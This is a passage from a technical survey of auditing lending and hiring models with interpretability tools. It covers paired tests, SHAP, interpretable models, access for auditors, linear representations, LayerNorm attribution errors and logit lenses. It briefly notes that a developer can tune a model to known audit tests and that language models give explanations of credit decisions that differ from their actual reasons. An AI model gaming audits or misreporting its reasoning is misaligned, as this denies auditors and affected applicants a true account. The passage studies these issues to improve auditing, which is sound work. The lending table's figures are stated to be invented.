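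Wang and Veitch (2025, *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*) tested this on Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. They used questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions, and trained small classifiers to pick the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a simple "truthful" direction to those heads made the model's answers more truthful, while editing random sets of 16 heads worked much less well. By the usual standard, this would have confirmed that truthfulness was located in the chosen heads.

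Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Editing the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as fine-tuning for truthfulness without restricting the change to particular heads, but editing a random set of 16 often worked just as well. When they edited 24 heads one at a time, five were each enough on their own, although none of the five had stood out in the original search. They conclude that a successful edit gives "little to no evidence" that the edited place encodes the behaviour.

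This is a serious problem for claims like the one about layer 18 in the clinical model, where the patch worked only after the researchers doubled it. Every head writes to the same residual stream, so a strong enough signal from almost any head may reach the later layers that produce the answer. In the lending example, an auditor could probably train head 14.3 so that the model approves more women, even if the head had never carried information about sex.

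One reply is that this is less of a risk with ordinary patching, which can only insert activations that the model produced on another prompt, whereas a trained edit can insert whatever produces the desired answer. Noising and ablation at least test whether the model's usual behaviour depends on the component, although self-repair can hide that dependence. Google DeepMind's team lists self-repair as one reason causal interventions don't give clean information. Random controls also help, as long as the auditor gives the random heads an equally good edit. When Wang and Veitch did this, their chosen heads no longer looked special.

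The other reply is that an edit can be useful even if it explains nothing. An employer that wants equal interview rates can use Karvonen and Marks's edit without knowing which components caused the gap, and can check the result by counting interviews. This doesn't help a lender that must tell an applicant why it refused a loan, because a successful edit is evidence about what a changed model would have decided, not about why the original model decided as it did.

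## The case for testing inputs and outcomes instead

A lender that owes an applicant a reason for a refusal can find one without editing the model, by running the application again with less debt and seeing whether the decision changes. Some researchers think audits should rely mainly on tests like this, which need only the facts in an application and the resulting decision, not the model's attention heads or activations. Others would require lenders to use a model simple enough to read.

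### Changing one fact at a time

In a paired-application test, an auditor submits the same file twice with one fact changed. Karvonen and Marks did this with CVs that differed only in signals of race or gender. In the invented results below, an auditor takes 1,000 loan applications from men and tests three changes to each, one at a time.

| Change to the file | Approved before | Approved after | Approval became refusal | Refusal became approval | Change in approval rate, in points (95% interval) |
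|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman's name instead of a man's | 70.0% | 67.0% | 60 files | 30 files | −3.0 (−4.9 to −1.1) |
| Income 10 per cent lower | 70.0% | 61.0% | 95 files | 5 files | −9.0 (−10.9 to −7.1) |
| Same facts in a different order | 70.0% | 70.4% | 40 files | 44 files | +0.4 (−1.4 to +2.2) |

If $b$ files out of $n$ change from approval to refusal and $c$ change the other way, the difference and its interval are

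$$\hat d = \frac{c-b}{n}, \qquad \hat d \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(c-b)^2/n}}{n}$$

The interval for the name change excludes zero, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance in which files were chosen. Pairing makes the test more precise because both versions of each file have the same income and debts. If the auditor had compared 1,000 men with 1,000 unrelated women and found the same two approval rates, the interval would run from −7.1 to +1.1 points and the auditor could conclude little.

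The last row shows the effect of reordering the facts, which is a check for noise. Reordering changed 84 decisions, almost as many as the 90 that changed with the name, but about equally in both directions. The auditor can conclude that the model treats women less favourably overall, but can't be confident that sex explains any particular refusal among the 60. Real credit models can be unstable too. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) altered the inputs to their model by about 1 per cent, and the predicted probability of default moved by 7.8 percentage points on average.

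*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a hypothesis test in which the null hypothesis works like a legal presumption. The choice of presumption can matter as much as the data. If the law presumes that the name has no effect, this auditor has enough evidence to reject the presumption. If the lender instead had to show a gap of less than 2 points, it would fail on the name change. Even the harmless reordering would narrowly miss the standard, because 1,000 files are too few to rule out a gap of 2.2 points.

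Cen and Alur compare auditing a model by its inputs and outcomes to crash-testing a car without inspecting every part. The auditor can test the model on hypothetical applicants before the lender uses it, and repeat the test after the developer changes the architecture.

New York City already requires yearly audits of the outcomes of automated hiring tools. Under Local Law 144, in effect since 2023, an independent auditor must calculate selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, then divide each group's rate by the highest group's to get an impact ratio. The auditor normally has to use records of past candidates. Those candidates differ in qualifications as well as sex, so a gap in selection rates doesn't isolate the effect of sex the way a paired test does.

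For a single decision, an auditor can use SHAP, which divides a model's output among the facts in the application. Suppose a model approves a loan with probability 0.60 when typical values replace the applicant's income and debts, 0.50 with only the real income, 0.55 with only the real debts, and 0.30 with both. Adding the income first lowers the probability by 0.10, and adding it second lowers it by 0.25, so its SHAP value is the average, −0.175. The debts get −0.125, and the two values add up to the whole drop of 0.30. Logit attribution also produces shares that add up, but SHAP's shares belong to facts an applicant would recognise. SHAP needs many runs of the model. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) needed about 440 to explain a language model's prediction for one loan with 21 facts.

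### Models simple enough to read

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019) is the usual source for the argument that important decisions should not rely on explanations added afterwards. An explanation that matched a model perfectly would be equivalent to the model and could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong for one applicant in ten, applicants cannot tell whether theirs is wrong. A model that people can read directly avoids this problem.

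The argument applies most directly to methods such as LIME that explain a substitute model. But a short account of what a few attention heads do, even one based on activation patching, is also a simplification and can be wrong about some applications.

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate, especially for structured data with meaningful features. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score based on more than 130 factors, which US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. On data from one Florida county, a model with three rules was about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Anyone can see, without special techniques, that the first rule uses sex. That doesn't make the rule fair, and a US lender could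 not use one like it.

Rudin proposed that regulators could forbid a black-box model for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A weaker version would require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

Some evidence from credit scoring supports her. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) describes the work of Bruce Hoadley, who designed scoring models at Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score. His models performed equally well on test data with anywhere from 27 to 36 applicant characteristics, and making them more complex did not improve them. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) used explanations of black-box models to choose the most useful features, then built readable models from those alone. This cut the number of features by more than 80 per cent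 without reducing accuracy.

Other results suggest that simpler models predict only slightly worse. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) found an average AUROC across 13 real datasets of 0.917 for four kinds of black-box model and 0.900 for a model that adds up one curve per feature. When they tried to rebuild the black boxes' predictions from SHAP values, they recovered about 80 per cent of the variation. Much of the remainder came from interactions between features, such as a debt that matters more at a low income, which separate curves cannot represent.

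Pratama and Tseng found a much larger gap on 32,581 public loan applications. Their combination of five models had an AUROC of 0.954, compared with 0.866 for logistic regression. At the thresholds they chose, logistic regression wrongly turned down 570 of 5,095 good applicants in the test set, while the combined model turned down 40. The extra rejections are a serious harm to applicants, although Pratama and Tseng didn't test stronger readable models such as rule lists or additive curves. The combined model caught only six more of the 1,422 defaults than a random forest, a simpler black box made of many decision trees.

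*How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) notes that even readable models, such as rule lists, decision trees and additive models, become harder to follow as they grow. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of policy decisions that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but also found that interpretable models were not inherently more explainable.

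The two approaches in this section also partly conflict. Rudin objects to telling applicants that $1,000 less debt would have changed the result, because the smallest sufficient change may differ from person to person and because the statement leaves out relevant information that isn't in the database. These objections are a reason not to rely on a single counterfactual, but they don't undermine a paired test across 1,000 files.

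The argument for readable models is weakest where the relevant information is text. *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (Golec and AlabdulJalil, 2025), a review of 60 studies, describes language models that assess risk from sources such as analyst reports and corporate disclosures. A lender could use a language model to turn such text into a table for a readable model, but the lender would then have to audit how the language model interpreted the text.

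### Language models as credit scorers and explainers

There may be little reason to use a language model for an ordinary loan form. AlMarri and colleagues took about 396,000 loans that the US platform LendingClub issued between 2007 and 2016, and asked three open language models for the probability that each borrower in a test set would repay. The language models got no examples or extra training. The researchers compared them with LightGBM, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, which they trained on 80 per cent of the loans. They calculated SHAP values for 250 loans.

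| | LightGBM | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| SHAP importance of loan grade | 0.013 | 0.079 | 0.065 | 0.025 |
| SHAP importance of loan sub-grade | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.004 |
| SHAP importance of loan term | 0.023 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| SHAP importance of share of credit limit used | 0.018 | 0.044 | 0.021 | 0.005 |

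The language models relied on many of the same facts as LightGBM but weighted them differently. Whether the loan ran for three years or five had little effect on their predictions. A higher interest rate raised LightGBM's predicted chance of repayment but lowered the chance predicted by all three language models. The language models weren't necessarily wrong, because LightGBM already had the sub-grade as a measure of risk, so the interest rate may have indicated something different in its predictions.

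The researchers also asked each language model whether a given fact would help or hurt an application. All three models' answers were that a high debt-to-income ratio would hurt, but Gemma's SHAP values suggested that higher ratios raised its estimate of repayment. A model's own explanation of a refusal may therefore not be the actual reason for it. However, the question was about the ratio in general, not a particular loan, and the SHAP values were rough estimates.

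In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regression and XGBoost, a tree-based method, on 39,239 LendingClub loans with 24 features. They then asked GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to name the features that mattered most for each prediction.

When the language models were given the correct ranking and told to copy it, they made one mistake in 3,000 attempts, a wrong feature name. When they had to name the four most important features without the ranking, they got between 6 and 23 per cent right on average. Choosing four of the 24 features at random would get about 17 per cent right, and three of the six combinations of language model and credit model did worse than that. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the range to between 18 and 52 per cent. A lender that let one of these language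 models choose the four reasons on a refusal notice would often send the applicant plausible reasons that the credit model had hardly used.

Geng and colleagues recommend using language models only to put a supplied ranking into words. Pratama and Tseng tried this with Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, and it failed in the case they examined. A 34-year-old applicant with an income of $92,000 wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The credit model gave a 94 per cent probability of default, mainly because of the size of the loan. Phi-2's explanation never mentioned the loan amount. It listed age, income and the venture as factors that raised the risk, although the attributions showed all three lowering it and the prompt had stated the direction for the main factors.

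This is one case from a small model, so it doesn't establish a failure rate, and current models may do better. Pratama and Tseng suggest checking automatically that the text names only factors from the supplied list, gives the right direction for each, and includes the most important one. Any of these checks would have caught the error, and a lender could run all three on every notice.

The checks depend on the attributions being right. In the same study, SHAP and LIME had eight of their ten most important features in common but ranked them differently, and the feature LIME ranked first was eleventh under SHAP. Testing inputs therefore doesn't prevent different measures of faithfulness from giving conflicting results.

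### How much access an auditor needs

Many companies rent a language model through an interface that returns text and sometimes token probabilities, but no activations. Geng and colleagues used their three commercial models this way. An outside auditor can't patch activations in such a model, but can send it 1,000 pairs of applications. If the interface returns probabilities, the auditor can compare margins as well as decisions.

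Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that testing a model only through its inputs and outputs is not enough. An auditor who sees only outputs has to guess which inputs will reveal a problem, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault. With full access to the weights, an auditor can use gradients to search for failures, retrain the model to expose hidden abilities and examine its activations. They also want auditors to see training data, documentation and the developer's internal test results.

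Only part of this argument supports component attributions, since much of it concerns searching for failures and retraining. Casper and colleagues also acknowledge that interpretability methods are imperfect. In their best example for an auditor, if no classifier could tell from a model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, this would be strong evidence that the model does not adapt its answers to the user's politics. An auditor could run the same test for an applicant's sex. Finding a classifier that succeeded would be less informative, because a model can represent sex without using it in the decision.

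The disagreement is narrower than the title suggests, because Cen and Alur defend access to outputs as a minimum and accept that it isn't always enough. Casper and colleagues also describe ways to give auditors more access without handing over the weights. An auditor could run approved analyses through a special interface, or work on the developer's premises under a confidentiality agreement, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities.

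Since Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024, open-weight models have weakened the argument that auditors must rely on outputs alone. All three language models that AlMarri and colleagues tested came out after that date. The researchers ran them on four graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each, and an auditor with similar equipment could record every activation. A lender can therefore make its model open to inspection by choosing one of these.

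The rules for rented models have changed less, and a lender still has no general right to see a vendor's activations. An auditor also cannot safely study an open model as a stand-in for a closed one, because models of similar accuracy can use different attention heads for the same task.

### What tests on inputs and outcomes miss

The most obvious gap in testing is the inputs that nobody tried. A form with 21 facts and five possible values for each allows about 477 trillion different applications. If an auditor changes the name on 1,000 randomly chosen files and no decision changes, a name change could still alter as many as 0.3 per cent of decisions (the upper limit of a 95 per cent interval), or 3,000 in a million. This limit applies only to applications like those in the sample.

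Proxies are harder to test for. Changing a name from a man's to a woman's leaves the rest of the file unchanged, including any career break or part-time work from which a model could infer sex. In Pratama and Tseng's data, a previous default had almost no importance of its own because the loan grade already reflected it. A paired test that changed only the record of default would probably find little effect, even though past defaults influenced decisions through the grade. The auditor could change related facts together, but would then have to decide which ones reflect the applicant's sex and which reflect their finances. Comparing actual approval rates for men and women would capture the effect of proxies, but would mix it with differences in ability to repay.

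Different mechanisms can also produce the same results. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race to COMPAS scores, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS might instead use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. A paired test can distinguish between these explanations if the auditor can vary one factor without changing the others. But if two mechanisms give the same result for every file tested, the test cannot show which one the model uses.

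A defender of these tests could answer that if two mechanisms produce the same decision on every possible application, no applicant is worse off under one than the other. That is a good answer for a fixed model and a complete set of applications, but lenders update their models and attract new kinds of customers, so a mechanism that was harmless last year may harm this year's applicants.

Cen and Alur acknowledge that tests on outputs also can't establish what the developers intended, which matters in much of US law. An investigator would learn more from the training data and the records of why the developers made their choices.

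## Can the output be divided among components? Linearity and normalisation

When two mechanisms give the same decision on every file an auditor tests, the auditor has to look inside the model to tell them apart. Logit attribution does this by dividing the logit difference among the components. Researchers call two assumptions about this division "linear", which makes them easy to confuse. One is that the residual stream is the sum of what the components wrote to it. The other is that the model represents a concept, such as an applicant's sex, as a direction in that stream.

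The sum holds by construction, but whether concepts are directions depends on training. A model could therefore represent sex as a direction but not income.

Logit attribution assumes that the final residual stream is a sum of component outputs, and it needs some way of handling the final normalisation layer. It doesn't need to assume that concepts are directions, because the unembedding matrix fixes the direction from "No" to "Yes". That assumption matters when someone says which concept a component's output represents, or edits a model by removing a direction for race or gender, as Karvonen and Marks did. Patching a whole head needs neither assumption, since the model recomputes everything after the swap.

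### Are concepts directions?

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent features as directions in their activations. A feature here is any property of the input that researchers try to read from the activations or change in them. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish two forms of the hypothesis in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. In the strong form, every feature a network uses is a direction, and in the weak form, some are.

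Plenty of evidence supports the weak form. Researchers have found directions for gender, sentiment, political leaning, and the latitude and longitude of places. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that training might favour such directions because networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, which can handle them with little distortion. Directions are also robust to the rescaling in normalisation layers. But the paper concludes that the strong form is "almost certainly false" for transformers.

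Counterexamples include days of the week and months of the year, which form circles in GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B, and the numbers in two-digit additions, which form spirals in several models. Researchers also could not find a linear form for some relations. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, a linear map takes countries to their capitals but not companies to their chief executives, apparently because companies and their chief executives appear together less often in the training text. A loan file contains many dates and amounts, so an auditor shouldn't assume that the model represents each fact in it as a single direction.

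A feature represented as a circle still lies in a plane, and an auditor can swap an activation's component in that plane between two prompts almost as easily as its component along a single direction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) found no known case of a pretrained large language model that stored a variable non-linearly and used it in its computation. It is therefore safer to say that features occupy small linear subspaces, the simplest of which is a single direction.

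The result can also depend on how the researcher defines the feature. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a small GPT on moves from the board game Othello, then trained linear classifiers to read the board from its activations. The classifiers were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate at telling black pieces from white, but 99 per cent accurate at telling whether a piece belonged to the player about to move. Similarly, in Discover's loan comparisons, an auditor might find no clear direction for "woman" but a very clear one for "not the same sex as the first applicant".

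Lee and colleagues also distinguish the claim that a model forms a linear representation from the claim that it uses one. They want researchers to name the model, layer, feature and dataset each time. Jin and Harrasse point out in *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models* that activations have so many dimensions that a linear classifier can easily separate even random labels. A classifier's success is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the representation.

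Reading a feature and changing it also involve different kinds of vector, according to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026). Suppose the average activations for men and women differ by (2, 0), and a classifier reads the first entry with weights (1, 0). If we describe the same model in coordinates that double the first entry, the difference becomes (4, 0), but the weights must become (0.5, 0) to give the same reading. The two vectors transform in opposite ways, so an auditor who trains a classifier for sex and then deletes the classifier's direction is assuming that this direction matches the difference between the groups, which is not guaranteed.

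What a direction represents can change during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in Gemma 3 that separated true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They included prompts declaring an "opposite day", so that the direction would track the facts rather than whichever answer the model was about to give. After they replayed a conversation about whether the model was conscious, answers to basic science questions kept roughly their old positions along the direction, but false answers to questions about the model's own experience were now on the "true" side. A science-fiction story presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. An auditor who finds a direction for "creditworthy" using single prompts would have to retest it before applying it to a lender's chatbot.

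### How much a flexible search can find

If some features are not directions, a natural response is to search for more complicated shapes. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can go wrong. The paper examines interchange interventions, in which a researcher predicts how the output should change after a swap. In newer versions, the researcher first trains an alignment map, a reversible function that rearranges the activation so that the hypothesised variable occupies a few entries. The researcher then swaps those entries and reverses the map.

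Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any reversible function, it can match any network to any algorithm for a task the network solves. The proof assumes, among other things, that no two prompts produce the same activations and that every output is reachable from each layer. Roughly, the activations still contain the whole prompt, so a powerful enough map can carry out the algorithm itself and then set the activations to values that produce the required answer.

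Their experiments suggest that this is also a problem in practice. They tested Pythia, a family of open models, on the indirect object task against an algorithm that tracks the order in which the names appear. With a non-linear map, untrained Pythia models with random weights matched the algorithm's predictions 100 per cent of the time, even though they can't have been following a procedure for finding indirect objects. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

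Restricting the search to linear maps is useful even if the linear representation hypothesis is partly false, because it makes an empty result harder to get. But *Parasite Features* (2026) found that linear maps can still link causally unrelated features, and that more expressive maps increase the risk. In one task, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

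An auditor who reports that a lending model stores sex in some subspace should therefore run the same search on a copy with random weights. If the copy also passes, the result comes from the search. Ordinary patching of a head uses no trained map, so the theorem doesn't affect it.

### Turning a normalised stream back into a sum

The sum that holds by construction is a sum of vectors, and it passes through the final normalisation layer before the model computes the logits. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies by the gain $\gamma$ and adds the constant $\beta$. Every step except dividing by the standard deviation allows an exact split among components.

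Write $u$ for the "Yes" column of the unembedding minus the "No" column. The gain multiplies each entry of the stream before the dot product with $u$, and multiplying the entries of $u$ instead gives the same answer:

$$(\gamma \odot z)\cdot u = z \cdot (\gamma \odot u)$$

Centring can move across in the same way. For any vector $v$ with mean $\bar v$,

$$\sum_i (x_i-\mu)\,v_i = \sum_i x_i\,(v_i-\bar v)$$

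because both sides equal $\sum_i x_i v_i - d\,\mu\,\bar v$, where $d$ is the number of entries. So we can leave the stream as it is, multiply $u$ by the gain and then subtract the mean of the result. Call this new vector $w$. The logit difference becomes

$$\Delta = \frac{x_{\text{final}}\cdot w}{\sigma} + \beta\cdot u$$

Researchers call this folding. The vector $w$ depends only on the weights, so software can compute it once and reuse it for every loan prompt.

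We can check this with the earlier example, where the stream was (4, 2, 0, −2), $u$ was (0.5, 0.2, −0.1, 0) and every gain was 1. The mean of $u$ is 0.15, so $w$ is (0.35, 0.05, −0.25, −0.15). Its dot product with the stream is 1.8, and dividing by 2.24 gives about 0.8, as before.

Heimersheim (2024) notes in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* that the same folding works for the normalisation before each attention and MLP layer. After folding, LayerNorm and RMSNorm differ very little, since each only divides the vector by one number.

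Folding cannot remove the normalisation scale, because the scale depends on every component at once. As Ferrando and colleagues describe it, centring projects the stream onto a flat surface, and dividing by the scale then moves it to a sphere of fixed radius. A component that writes a long vector therefore shrinks the contributions of all the others, even if its own vector has nothing to do with "Yes" or "No". Freezing the scale leaves out this effect.

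### Removing the head from the two-entry model

In the two-entry model with RMSNorm, the embedding added (1, 1) to the stream, the head added (5, 1) and the MLP layer added (1, −1). The final stream was (7, 1) and the scale was 5. The logit difference was 1.2, and logit attribution assigned 0.8 of it to the head.

Deleting the head's output and keeping the other two leaves the stream at (2, 0). With the scale frozen at 5, the logit difference is 2/5, or 0.4, which matches what remains after subtracting the head's share. But the model would recalculate the scale as $\sqrt{(4+0)/2} \approx 1.41$, giving a logit difference of 2/1.41, or about 1.41. This is higher than the original 1.2, so removing the head that was credited with two-thirds of the preference for "Yes" strengthens that preference.

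To see why, split the head's vector into (3, 3) and (2, −2). The second part favours "Yes". The first adds the same amount to both entries, so it contributes nothing to the difference but makes the stream longer, and the longer stream reduces everyone's share. (LayerNorm would remove this particular vector by centring, but with hundreds of entries there are many other ways to lengthen the stream without favouring either answer.)

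In general, if a component $c$ changes the scale from $s'$ to $s$ by being present, the effect of removing it is

$$\Delta-\Delta_{\text{without }c} = \underbrace{\frac{c\cdot w}{s}}_{\text{its share}} + \underbrace{(x_{\text{final}}-c)\cdot w\left(\frac1s-\frac1{s'}\right)}_{\text{rescaling of the others}}$$

The head's share is 0.8 and its rescaling term is −1.01, for a total of −0.21. The table below shows the same calculation for each component. A negative effect means that removing the component strengthens "Yes".

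| Component removed | Share with the scale frozen | Logit difference after removal | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0 | 1.41 | −0.21 |
| Head | 0.8 | 1.41 | −0.21 |
| MLP layer | 0.4 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| Total | 1.2 | | −0.12 |

The figures 0.4 and 1.41 measure different things, so neither is simply wrong. The first is the part of the score that came from the embedding and the MLP layer in the actual run, at the scale the model used. The second is the score recomputed with the head's output set to zero. Only the shares add up to the score, but a claim that the model would have answered differently without the head needs the recomputed figure. Here that figure contradicts the claim, although the shares seem to support it.

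The gap is much smaller when an auditor swaps the head's output instead of deleting it. On the corrupted prompt, the head wrote (1, 5), which has the same length as (5, 1). With the MLP layer's output held fixed, the stream becomes (3, 5). The logit difference is −0.4 with the frozen scale and −0.49 with the recomputed one, so both favour "No". Deletion also shortens the stream in real models, and the resulting boost to the remaining components is one cause of self-repair.

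### The size of the error in GPT-2

Freezing the LayerNorm scale causes a large error in the shares assigned to heads in GPT-2 Small, even though removing just one of the 157 contributors to the final stream might be expected to hardly affect the scale. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared each head's frozen-scale share with the effect of subtracting the head's output from the final stream and recomputing LayerNorm. Across 1,000 passages of 512 tokens, the average gap between the two was 49 per cent of the average effect, with a 95 per cent interval of 30 to 66 per cent.

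An error this large is possible because, in the formula for removal, the change in scale multiplies everything else in the logit. Even a small change can matter if the rest of the logit is large. Baroni and colleagues measured the logit of the correct next token on its own. In a logit difference, two large logits may mostly cancel, so the error may be smaller. The 49 per cent figure therefore does not apply directly to a "Yes" minus "No" score, but it does mean that an auditor should recompute the normalisation for the few heads that matter most. This takes very little computing power, since only the last step changes.

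### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

A more drastic solution is to remove the division from the model. Heimersheim did this for GPT-2 Small by replacing the standard deviation with a constant, its average over a few prompts. Replacing it in every layer at once broke the model irreparably. Heimersheim succeeded by replacing it in one normalisation layer at a time and training the model for a while after each replacement. The layers that feed the MLPs came first, then those for the queries and keys, then those for the values, which were more sensitive, and finally the one before the unembedding. The first token of each prompt needed its own constant for most of the process, because the residual stream vector has a much larger norm there.

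The whole procedure used about 500 million tokens of text and two hours on one graphics processor. The finished model scored 29.5 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, compared with 30.0 per cent for a copy that had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm.

Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. To keep training stable, they added a penalty for streams whose standard deviation differed from the average. The table gives the loss on held-out web text, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct next token.

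| Model | Extra training, LayerNorm kept | Extra training, LayerNorm removed | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

An increase of 0.067 means that the probability of the correct token fell by about 6 per cent on a typical token, and an increase of 0.014 means about 1 per cent. Training for longer did not eliminate the gap.

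In the models without LayerNorm, the error in logit attribution necessarily fell to zero, because with a constant scale a component's share and the effect of removing it are the same quantity. For attribution patching, Baroni and colleagues compared the estimates with exact patches of the residual stream on 480 indirect object prompts, and found no improvement after removing LayerNorm. This was more surprising, since Nanda had called LayerNorm "a particularly thorny nonlinearity" for these gradient-based estimates. The errors probably come from the other non-linear steps, such as the softmax in attention and the activation functions in the MLP layers.

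Removing LayerNorm also made the models overconfident. Baroni and colleagues traced part of this to three "confidence neurons" in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Medium, which write large vectors that affect all logits about equally. With LayerNorm, such a vector increases the norm of the residual stream, so the other contributions are scaled down and the prediction becomes less confident, much as with the embedding in the two-entry model. Without LayerNorm, ablating the three neurons had no effect on the loss. Logit attribution would assign neurons like these a near-zero share of any logit difference, although they influence its size. This matters if a lender approves only when the difference exceeds a threshold.

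The overconfidence was occasionally extreme. On The Pile, a more varied collection of text, the average loss of GPT-2 XL rose from 2.4 to 130 without LayerNorm, but the median rose only from 1.01 to 1.09. A tiny number of passages accounted for nearly all of the increase in the average.

Heimersheim took the success of the removal as evidence that freezing the scale "probably does not obscure important model behaviour". The 49 per cent error makes this look optimistic for logit attribution. A model that can learn to work with a constant scale, given more training, may not already behave as if its scale were constant. For the same reason, an auditor can't explain a bank's model by studying a copy without LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues say that the two models' internals are similar but advise caution about using one as a proxy for the other. A bank could instead deploy the copy, which would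 give exact shares but slightly worse predictions and poorer confidence estimates. So far the evidence for this option is limited to GPT-2.

### When later heads erase what earlier ones wrote

Exact shares can still mislead, because a later component may cancel an earlier one. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023), the researchers found this in GELU-4L, a language model with four layers and a 512-entry stream. They measured how much of a head's output $b$ was still present in the stream $a$ at later points:

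$$\text{projection ratio} = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}$$

The ratio is 1 when the output is fully present and 0 when nothing remains along its direction. For head 0.2, the ratio rose to about 1 when the head wrote its output and stayed there until the end of layer 1. It fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of those eight heads wrote vectors pointing the opposite way, which together removed about 90 per cent of the output.

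The later heads were responding to head 0.2 rather than opposing it by coincidence. When the researchers subtracted its output from the input to the later heads' values, most of the erasure stopped and the ratio after layer 2 was 0.91. One possible reason for the erasure is that the residual stream has limited capacity. A head may write information for the next layer or two to use, and later heads may then remove it to free space.

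Logit attribution assumes that a component's output reaches the unembedding unchanged. It assigned large shares to head 0.2, and large shares of the opposite sign to the heads that erased that head's output. The two sets of shares had a correlation of −0.70 across predictions. The shares still add up to the correct total, but a report that lists only the heads with the largest shares in favour of an answer could include one with almost no net effect.

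Janiak and colleagues then wrote prompts to exploit this. One ended "either on the top or on the", and the model correctly predicted "bottom" ahead of "top". Head 0.2 had a substantial share of that preference. To test whether the share reflected the prompt, they gave the head input from 300 unrelated passages. The share barely changed, so the head would have appeared to favour "bottom" whatever the text. Four other heads with high shares saw them fall substantially in the same test.

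The study recommends averaging over prompts with different correct answers and combining logit attribution with activation patching. Both are practical for a lending model. However, the study covers one head in one very small model and doesn't show how common erasure is in the models that banks might use.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens at middle layers

The logit lens is more exposed to later changes than logit attribution, because it takes a reading before the later layers have run. If $h_\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$ and $F_k$ is what layer $k$ adds, then the model's logits are

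$$\operatorname{Norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k\ge \ell} F_k\Big)W_U$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The logit lens leaves out the sum and computes $\operatorname{Norm}(h_\ell)\,W_U$. This is legitimate arithmetic, but reading the result as the model's provisional answer requires a further assumption, that the middle layers already use the same directions for "Yes" and "No" as the last layer. Nothing in the architecture guarantees that.

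Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the assumption works reasonably well for GPT-2 but badly for several other models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 on their example text. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the token the model had just read.

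The logit lens is also biased towards certain words. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average probability distribution over words differed from the model's final one by 4 to 5 bits. The final distributions of a 160-million-parameter and a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits. So without unrelated sentences for comparison, Tatsat and Shater could not tell whether GPT-2's early preference for "fall" over "rise" came from their text or from the lens.

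The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues adds a translation step for each layer:

$$\operatorname{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\,W_U$$

They train the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ on ordinary text, so that the result matches the model's final predictions as closely as possible. The vector compensates for what the later layers add on average, and the matrix handles changes in the directions the layers use. This greatly reduced the bias, and the predictions were more accurate for every model family they tested.

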